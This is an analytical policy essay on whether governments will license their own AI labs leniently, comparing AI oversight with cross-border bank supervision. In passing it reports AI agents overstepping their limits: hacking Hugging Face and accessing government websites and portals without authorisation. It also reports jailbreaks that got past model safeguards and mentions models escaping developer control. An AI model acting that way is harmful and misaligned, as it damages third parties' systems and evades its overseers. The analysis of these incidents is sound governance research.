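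In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump credited America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An administration that thinks this way has a motive for lenient approvals. But the order is not forbearance, because the government had no existing rule to leave unenforced. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs had already submitted models for government tests, so the order partly formalised this practice.

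The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. If that is right, the United States has a kind of licence whose standards outsiders cannot read, and they cannot tell from the secrecy whether those standards are lenient or tough.

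On 10 November, two members of Congress, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government review of AI models compulsory. Developers would generally have to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it anyway if the government didn't finish its review in time. A model could therefore be released without a completed review if the reviewers were overstretched.

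### Washington against the states

The labs have asked the federal government to protect them from state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that federal law displace state law, known as pre-emption, for labs that cooperate voluntarily with Washington. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

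The administration has gone a long way toward meeting the request without a statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. The Justice Department joined a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC denies the agency has this power.

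Utah's bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, was closer to frontier safety. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 a White House office told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

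The administration used letters, lawsuits and money to stop other authorities from imposing duties on American labs, which is strong evidence of federal leniency. The pattern in American banking was the reverse, with state examiners softer than federal ones. Most states have no large lab to protect, so they may have less to lose by being strict.

California is the exception, because it regulated its labs before most other states did even though it had the most to lose. In September 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required annual independent audits of the largest developers, noting in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire outside auditors.

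Congress has been less accommodating than the White House. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the government halt dangerous models. As introduced, it would also have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, rewrote that clause so that stricter state laws would survive.

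Democrats won majorities in both houses from January 2027 in the midterm elections, but a binding law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast essay in favour of stronger rules, Wiblin expects that vote to be hard to win, although four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. Public opinion therefore cannot explain the administration's reluctance to adopt such rules.

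### The accord and the inquiries

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's now-preferred term for artificial intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports. Each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Wirecard also had an outside auditor, EY, which approved its accounts for years.

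The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* says the accord is partly enforceable, because the FTC might punish a lab that broke a public promise. But the administration has not explained how it will verify compliance. The labs have taken on more obligations than they had before, but fewer than a law would impose, so the accord doesn't show whether the government is lenient.

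The FTC's investigation of OpenAI is a clearer sign of toughness. It concerns the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened his own inquiry into the breach. Neither inquiry has produced a public penalty. The FTC's independence is also open to question because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the body Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Sacks is an outside participant in the group.

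Jay Clayton, who heads the task force and is also director of national intelligence, has taken a firmer tone than the President. He said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and he is considering mandatory incident reports. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, he told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Clayton has named the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models for overseeing risk. The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so its report is due in early 2027.

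### Punishing Anthropic

The American government has also been harsh with a domestic lab. In February 2026 Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to back down over his concern that the military could use Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones.

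Two courts have since reached different results under different rules. In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on the use of AI. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work, though the rest of the government may still buy it.

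The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that being American doesn't protect a lab from its own government. It is weak evidence of how strictly the government would examine a model's dangers, because the Pentagon objected to restrictions that Anthropic had chosen to impose. If anything, it suggests that a licensing authority under political control could press a lab to remove safeguards. Unlike a bank supervisor, which has little reason to want a bank to be less careful, a government may also be the lab's customer.

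In June the administration used export controls against Anthropic, a step much closer to a licensing decision. The restrictions cut off access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and the models returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticizes the government for giving little or no justification. It adds that Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate.

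An administration that says it does not license AI models can evidently still interrupt the supply of a domestic lab's models, as it did in June. Because it published no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted because the models were dangerous or for some other reason. By contrast, when the Federal Reserve stopped Wells Fargo from growing, it published what the bank had to fix. The June episode shows that the administration was willing to be tough on a domestic lab, but it is poor evidence of scrutiny.

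In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft law of its own. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Labs could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The draft would also override some state laws and bar every other department from suspending a model, which might prevent a repeat of the June halt.

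A company that drafts its own regulation meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, since the industry's intent is plain. The other parts are missing, because Congress has not adopted the draft and the draft would add to the government's explicit powers. It would create a legal power to stop a model, which no federal statute now spells out. The threshold is high, however, because a regulator would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before it could act.

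### Nvidia as a national champion

Nvidia, which makes the chips most labs depend on, has received favours that no American lab can match. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after a scandal over his relationship with a woman American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors.

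The Commerce Department's conduct is more relevant to supervision. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling restricted chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The handover might have been leniency, but it might also have been an escalation, since the Justice Department can prosecute. The Commerce Department had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, under a lenient policy adopted openly after months of lobbying by Huang. Trump's call to the board remains the best evidence that an American president will intervene for a technology champion, though it concerned a chief executive's job and not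 a safety decision.

### France, Mistral and the AI Act

Europe's clearest case of a government defending its own lab came before there were any rules to enforce. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating how its AI Act should treat large general-purpose models, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding duties for such models and proposed codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, and argued publicly against strict rules. Germany also had a domestic lab to consider, Aleph Alpha.

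The three governments lost on the main point, because the compromise of December 2023 put binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models. The duties were heavier for the most powerful models, identified mainly by the computing power used to train them. Open-source developers, a group that then included Mistral, received some exemptions. President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, warning that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. French leniency influenced the law only in part, because other governments and the European Parliament also had a say.

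The Act also gives supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission's AI Office rather than to a home-state authority such as France's, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. This arrangement resembles the European Central Bank's supervision of large banks more than the passport that let Malta license crypto firms for the whole EU. Four months is too short a time to show whether the Commission is as strict with Mistral as with American labs. Mistral continued to lobby after the Act passed. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

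### China's filing rules

China comes closest to requiring pre-release approval. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion has had to assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, the company draws up at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The list of unacceptable content begins with violations of "core socialist values". The duty to assess and file does not cover training, or models that a company uses only internally.

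The rules have delayed domestic firms without keeping many of them out. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. Its register lists only accepted services, so outsiders can't calculate its refusal rate. They also can't compare its treatment of domestic and foreign applicants, because OpenAI and other leading American labs do not offer their chatbots in mainland China.

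China therefore shows that a state doesn't always go easy on its own labs. It made prominent companies wait over political content, which the government cares about. The filings are much weaker evidence of how it would treat a model that might help someone build a weapon, since a test of a chatbot's answers isn't designed to measure that. A state may be strict about risks to its own authority while being lax about risks that fall partly on foreigners.

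### Who tests whose models

The American body that tests AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

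The administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, La Nación). Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the centre more influence and money. ESMA's reviewers marked BaFin down for reporting too closely to its ministry, although they found no concrete evidence of interference. Likewise, nobody has shown that the White House changed any of the centre's findings. Still, the centre is small and has no permanent head, so it is badly placed to refuse a lab that the President admires.

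In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Favouritism is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, but the commerce department promotes American industry and had an obvious interest in publishing the results.

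The centre's predecessor also published unflattering results about an American lab's model, when the White House, under President Biden, was keener on safety testing. In November 2024, it and the British institute reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the American institute's tests.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, comes closest to an outside examiner of American models. It has no legal power to demand access to them, so it depends on the labs' consent. The British government also has a conflict of interest, because in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that it hoped would bring investment. The institute's joint tests with its American counterpart can't show which of the two is stricter, for the same reason that joint examinations of American banks can't. To allow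 that comparison, the two institutes would have to test the same model separately and publish both results.

States without a leading lab have acted after a foreign one caused trouble. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 and ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025. In 2026 Australia opened an inquiry into an OpenAI agent's access to a government portal. These responses were tough, but they don't show how the same authorities would treat a champion of their own. Australia's inquiry and Clayton's instruction to Anthropic after the visa applications both followed an agent's use of a government website. The host state opened an inquiry, while the home state told the lab to help with repairs. This fits the suspicion of home leniency, but the comparison is only suggestive because the incidents involved different labs and may have differed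 in seriousness.

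## Whether the banking evidence carries over to AI licensing

The fear that states would approve their own labs' models without real scrutiny rests on four premises:

1. The home state gains when its lab succeeds.
2. Part of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people in other countries.
3. The licensing authority depends on the lab for much of what it knows about the model.
4. A dangerous model is hard to recognise before it causes harm.

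The licensing authority has a motive to be lenient because its own country gains while harm falls abroad. The authority also depends on the lab, and risks are hard to foresee, so officials can easily hide their leniency, sometimes even from themselves.

### Gains at home, harm abroad

Economists have tested the motive directly on banks. Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, modelled a supervisor who learns how likely a weak bank is to recover and must either close it or let it continue. Closing the bank returns the money invested in it. If the bank continues, its shareholders collect the gain from a recovery, while depositors and the wider economy bear most of the loss from a failure. A supervisor who counts only the gains and losses of its own country's residents will therefore close the bank too late when the depositors and borrowers are foreign and the shareholders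 are domestic, and too early when the shareholders are foreign.

The supervisor closes the bank if its chance of recovery is below

[(1 − D)d + (1 − E)(1 − d) + (1 − A)c] / [(1 − D)d + (1 − E)(R − d) + (1 − A)c]

Here D, E and A are the foreign shares of the bank's deposits, equity and assets. d is the share of its funding that comes from debt, R is what each euro invested returns if the bank recovers, and c is the damage to the economy per euro invested if it fails. Beck and colleagues set d at 0.9, R at 1.085 and c at 0.5. If half the deposits are foreign, the threshold is 1.05 / 1.135, or 92.5%, so the supervisor tolerates a 7.5% risk of failure.

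| Bank | Highest risk of failure the supervisor tolerates |
|---|---|
| Wholly domestic | 5.4% |
| Half the assets foreign | 6.4% |
| Half the deposits foreign | 7.5% |
| Half the equity foreign | 2.8% |

If each of the three is half foreign, the figure returns to 5.4%, because the supervisor ignores the same share of the gains and the losses.

Beck and colleagues studied 55 banks in 15 countries where authorities intervened between 2007 and 2009. They measured leniency by the price of insuring a bank's debt against default three days before the intervention, since a high price means that the authorities had let the bank come close to failure. The price was 0.8% to 1.3% higher for each additional percentage point of foreign deposits or assets, and 0.8% to 1% lower for each additional point of foreign equity. Prices were highest for Washington Mutual and Iceland's three big banks. The Icelandic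 banks had many foreign depositors and borrowers, but their shareholders were almost all Icelandic. Incentives, as well as a weak supervisor, may therefore have contributed to Iceland's late action.

The sample is small, and the pattern appears only after controlling for other differences between banks, such as size. Authorities also stepped in earlier at larger banks, the opposite of what leniency toward national champions would predict. But this is the best available evidence that supervisors are slower to act partly because the harm falls abroad, and not only because they favor a domestic firm.

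An AI licence poses a similar choice. Suppose that releasing a model brings gains worth 10 if all goes well and does harm worth 990 if something goes wrong. For the world as a whole, release is worthwhile if the risk is below 1%. If the home state gets 80% of the gains and would suffer 20% of the harm, it weighs 8 against 198 and will accept any risk below 3.9%. If it got half of the gains and would suffer half of the harm, its limit would be 1%.

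Harm abroad therefore makes a home state lenient only if the state's share of the gains also exceeds its share of the harm. That is plausible for a lab that has its owners and staff at home, pays its taxes there, and has customers everywhere. But foreign customers also benefit from a useful model, which brings the two shares closer together.

### What the authority can find out

The supervisors of Danske, Wirecard and Landsbanki all relied heavily on what the firms told them. An AI authority could do better in one respect, because it can run the model itself, whereas a bank examiner has to judge a loan from documents the bank supplies.

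Bank examiners know what a bad loan looks like, and American supervisors are almost never surprised when a bank closes. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which discusses licensing as one option, that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly in new models and go undetected. They concede that it is unclear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous". They want models tested before release, scrutinized by outside experts and monitored afterwards. The banking evidence offers little insight into good-faith errors by an authority that looked hard and found nothing, and such errors may be common with AI.

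A model can also become more capable after the authority has approved it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers get more out of a finished model by having it try a problem many times or by connecting it to tools and a memory. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 arithmetic operations in training might then need only 10^24. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is especially risky above 10^25 training operations, so a lab could stay under that threshold and still reach the capability it was meant to cover.

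### The rivalry argument

The home state's gain from a successful bank is mostly economic, but many officials think the main gain from a successful AI lab is national security. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, reconstructs and attacks their reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. On this view, the national security benefit of each month of extra speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove, so a state should win the race first and regulate later. Abiri finds versions of this reasoning in Washington, in Beijing and in the labs' submissions to the American government. He argues that it depends on three assumptions.

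One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri cites a ranking based on users' votes in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. But popularity among users is an imperfect guide to military or scientific capability, and analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, believe that an early leader gains compounding advantages. Short leads also don't clearly favour oversight, because a 60-day review would use up a third of a six-month lead.

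Another assumption is that regulation slows developers down enough to matter. Abiri disputes this, citing the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which start-ups test products under supervision. It cut the time to authorisation by 40%, and firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though these firms had passed a selection process, so the tests may not have caused the difference. He also notes that the median American review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. But he measures AI leads in months, so a ten-month review could outlast a lead. He concedes that badly designed rules are costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 costs American banks more than $50 billion a year.

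The last assumption is that being first in AI makes a country safer. Abiri argues that lightly governed AI would first help adversaries with disinformation and cyberattacks, and later put biological weapons within reach of small groups. In the long run, it could leave states with systems that nobody controls. Abiri also argues that if every state relaxes its rules to get ahead, none gains a lasting lead and all are more exposed.

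Even if Abiri is right that the race is a bad bargain, officials who believe a strict review would help a rival still have a reason to be lenient. In 2023, China's regulators dropped a general requirement for prior licensing from their draft rules on generative AI, though they kept security assessments and content rules. Reuters attributed the softer version to a wish to support the industry.

Finance has a milder version of the same pressure. In a model that Beck and colleagues summarise, competing national regulators may set capital requirements too low, because each ignores the stability that its strictness brings to other countries. The Swiss government's reluctance to move ahead of rival financial centres fits that model. But finance ministers did not think that losing market share in banking would mean losing a war, so the pressure on an AI authority could be considerably stronger than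 any in the banking record.

### Few firms, few experts and no capital ratio

Other differences make leniency more likely, or at least harder to detect. American examiners supervised thousands of banks and could close a small one without much public attention. In a country with two or three leading labs, any refusal is a political event, and the authority may have few other decisions to show that it treats firms alike. Researchers would also have too few decisions to repeat the comparisons that revealed leniency in the United States and Germany.

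Expertise is also scarce, and the labs can pay for it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) noted that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. But competent staff are not enough on their own, as Malta's crypto licensing showed.

The most important difference may be that AI safety has no accepted measure. Birchler could calculate what the Swiss filter was worth to Credit Suisse because the rules specified how much capital the bank needed. Even when banks and their governments have manipulated capital ratios, Gropp and colleagues could measure how. An authority that approves an AI model on an overall judgement of its safety has no set figure to compare its decision with. It could be lenient every time without breaking or relaxing any written rule,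 and a later inquiry would have trouble proving it.

Finally, the state may be the lab's customer, as the Pentagon was during its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards. A ministry that wants to use a model has its own reason to want it approved. Technical controls would offer little protection against the state. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a finished model and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model.

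### Reasons to expect more caution

A large enough catastrophe would strike the home state as well. If the harm in the example above were 99,990 instead of 990, the world's limit would fall to 0.01% and the home state's to 0.04%. The home state would still accept four times the risk the world would, but both limits would be far stricter than before. British depositors could lose their savings with little effect on Iceland's voters, whereas a pandemic would reach the home state too. Home leniency is therefore most worrying for harms that are large but limited to certain places, such as an attack on a foreign country's hospitals.

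This reassurance holds only if the state takes the catastrophe seriously. Iceland also had a great deal to lose from Landsbanki's failure, but its authorities acted late.

Security agencies have their own reasons to be careful. They worry about foreign hackers, stolen models and domestic terrorists, and unlike a finance ministry they don't usually count a firm's profits as a success. That is an argument for giving them a role in reviews, as the American AI Security Act would. But they may also want a powerful model for their own operations, and because they tend to work in secret, other countries can't easily check their judgements.

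A licence is also a single decision, unlike most banking forbearance. The FME was lenient towards Landsbanki largely by not writing letters, and investigators needed more than a year to reconstruct what it had failed to do. A licence has a date and a file, so ESMA could begin reviewing Malta's decision within three months. To review an AI licence, however, outsiders would need access to the file and the criteria, and the American framework for reviewing models is secret. Because a licence is a single decision, the lab also knows when to lobby.

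### Proposals that borrow from finance and aviation

Several groups have looked to other industries for ways to keep national AI rules from being too weak, a concern similar to the one about lenient home supervisors in banking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that an AI system may cause harm outside the country where it was developed, and that firms may move to avoid stricter rules. It adds that international coordination has drawbacks, including long negotiations and less room for countries to experiment.

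Trager, Harack and colleagues come closest to a remedy for home-state leniency in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They warn that regulation country by country will probably be inadequate in some places, and propose an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of firms. Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also deny those states specialised chips. They suggest making this enforcement a condition of certification, so that states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas normally they have to act together to enforce them.

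The design comes from two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites the same three bodies because they check whether countries have adopted good rules and, in some cases, whether they enforce them.

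Under this plan national regulators would still examine the labs, partly so that states with leading labs need not reveal industrial secrets. The plan could miss the kind of failure seen in the banking cases. Malta had enough staff and Germany had detailed rules, so both might have passed a general inspection even though they failed in supervising individual firms. Trager and colleagues would let the new organisation monitor firms directly, but only for states that wanted this, which a state protecting its champion would not. Other countries would also be unlikely to ban American AI products because of one lenient approval.

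Clark and Hadfield would instead bring in private regulators. Governments would set the results they want, license private firms to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from one of those firms. They discuss credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 as failures of mixed public and private oversight. The Boeing case is also an example of home supervision, since an American regulator oversaw an American manufacturer.

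In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), a later version of Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators could work worldwide but would need a licence from each country where they operate. A host country could then refuse a regulator that the lab's home state had accepted. But labs would choose their own regulators, much as Countrywide chose a friendlier supervisor in 2007. If countries recognised one another's tests, as Hadfield and Clark suggest they could, the arrangement would work like the European passport. Clark worked for OpenAI when the two wrote the first paper and for Anthropic by the second, so his employers would be among the firms being regulated. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal study of such markets, assumes that good regulators affect all firms equally, and acknowledges that this assumption fails if countries set different requirements.

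Other authors are more cautious about the analogies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to copy the FATF, whose members review one another. It objects that financial rules work through banks, while a developer can train a model on its own computers without any such intermediary. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) praises ICAO and the IMO for combining common standards with audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

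### Copying the remedies

None of these proposals is based on measuring whether the institution it copies made home supervisors stricter. There is some evidence on the remedies tried in banking and securities supervision.

| Remedy | Evidence that it reduced leniency | Cost | What AI licensing would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host powers | Britain obtained a cash reserve and a deposit cap from Landsbanki, both after the first run | Funds that a group can't move between countries, and possibly excessive strictness | A way to keep a foreign model out, and a market the lab wants |
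| Peer review | Frank reports on Germany and Malta, but a vote that cleared Denmark and Estonia | Low; the Wirecard review took about ten weeks | Access to the licence file and the model, and no votes for interested states |
| Rotation | Federal examiners rated the same banks about a tenth of a point worse than state examiners | State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades | Two capable authorities with equal access, and repeated examinations |
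| Central supervisor | Risk weights rose by 7.1 points more at German banks that moved to the ECB | Less accurate risk models, and risky loans that moved to banks outside its reach | A treaty or common law, its own testers, and coverage of smaller labs |

The case for host powers depends on how much of a firm's business is abroad. In Beck and colleagues' model, a home supervisor is unbiased toward a bank with small foreign branches, because nearly all the consequences fall at home, but too lenient toward a bank with large ones. A host that supervises a subsidiary tends to be too strict, because the shareholders live elsewhere. *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking*, a theoretical paper by Cuijpers and Vlahu, suggests that loosening the limits on lending within a banking group can increase risk-taking, because the parent can draw on its subsidiaries' resources. This supports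 Britain's refusal in 2008 to let Heritable lend the Icesave money back to Landsbanki.

A host regulator can hold on to the capital of a foreign bank's subsidiary, but AI has no equivalent. A host can block a chatbot, as Italy did, but it can't recall a model once it has been released for download, or stop a weapon that someone designed with the model in a third country. Host powers would therefore work best against harms to a lab's own customers and hardly at all against the worst harms. The host would also have to be willing to go without the model, which is easier for the European Union than for a small state.

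Peer review might work better for AI than it did for banks. Most countries have no frontier lab, so unlike the supervisors who voted on Danske, their reviewers could criticise a lenient approval without worrying that the same standard would soon apply to them. But they might worry about losing access to American or Chinese technology, and many of these countries lack staff who could judge the tests. A useful panel would need experts from countries without a lab, and those experts would need to see the model as well as the paperwork.

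Rotation is the only remedy for which researchers have compared two supervisors of the same firm over many years. But it limits leniency only while the stricter supervisor is in charge. For AI, institutes from two countries could take turns or test the same model separately. Labs release too few leading models to compare the institutes statistically with any reliability, but a large disagreement over a single model would still be informative. Either way, the lab's government would have to let a foreign authority examine one of its most valuable technologies, the intrusion that Trager and colleagues tried to avoid.

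A central supervisor has the strongest evidence in its favour and would be the hardest to create. Beck and Wagner (2013), in *Supranational Supervision: How Much and for Whom?*, argue from a simple model that central supervision is most likely to help when a failure does a lot of harm across borders and the countries are similar. Advanced AI meets the first condition better than most banks do, but the United States and China are far less alike than Germany and France. This points to a common authority among similar countries, such as the EU's AI Office, but this would leave out most of the leading labs' home states.

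European governments had long refused to create a central supervisor for banks, on grounds that would also apply to AI. In a May 2012 draft, Beck and colleagues listed the obstacles, including the need for a new treaty and the belief that banking was too critical a sector to hand over. A month later, euro-area governments agreed to create a central supervisor because the debt crisis had made separate national supervision look more dangerous than losing control. An AI authority might also have to wait for a crisis, which is a serious drawback if it is meant to prevent the first crisis.
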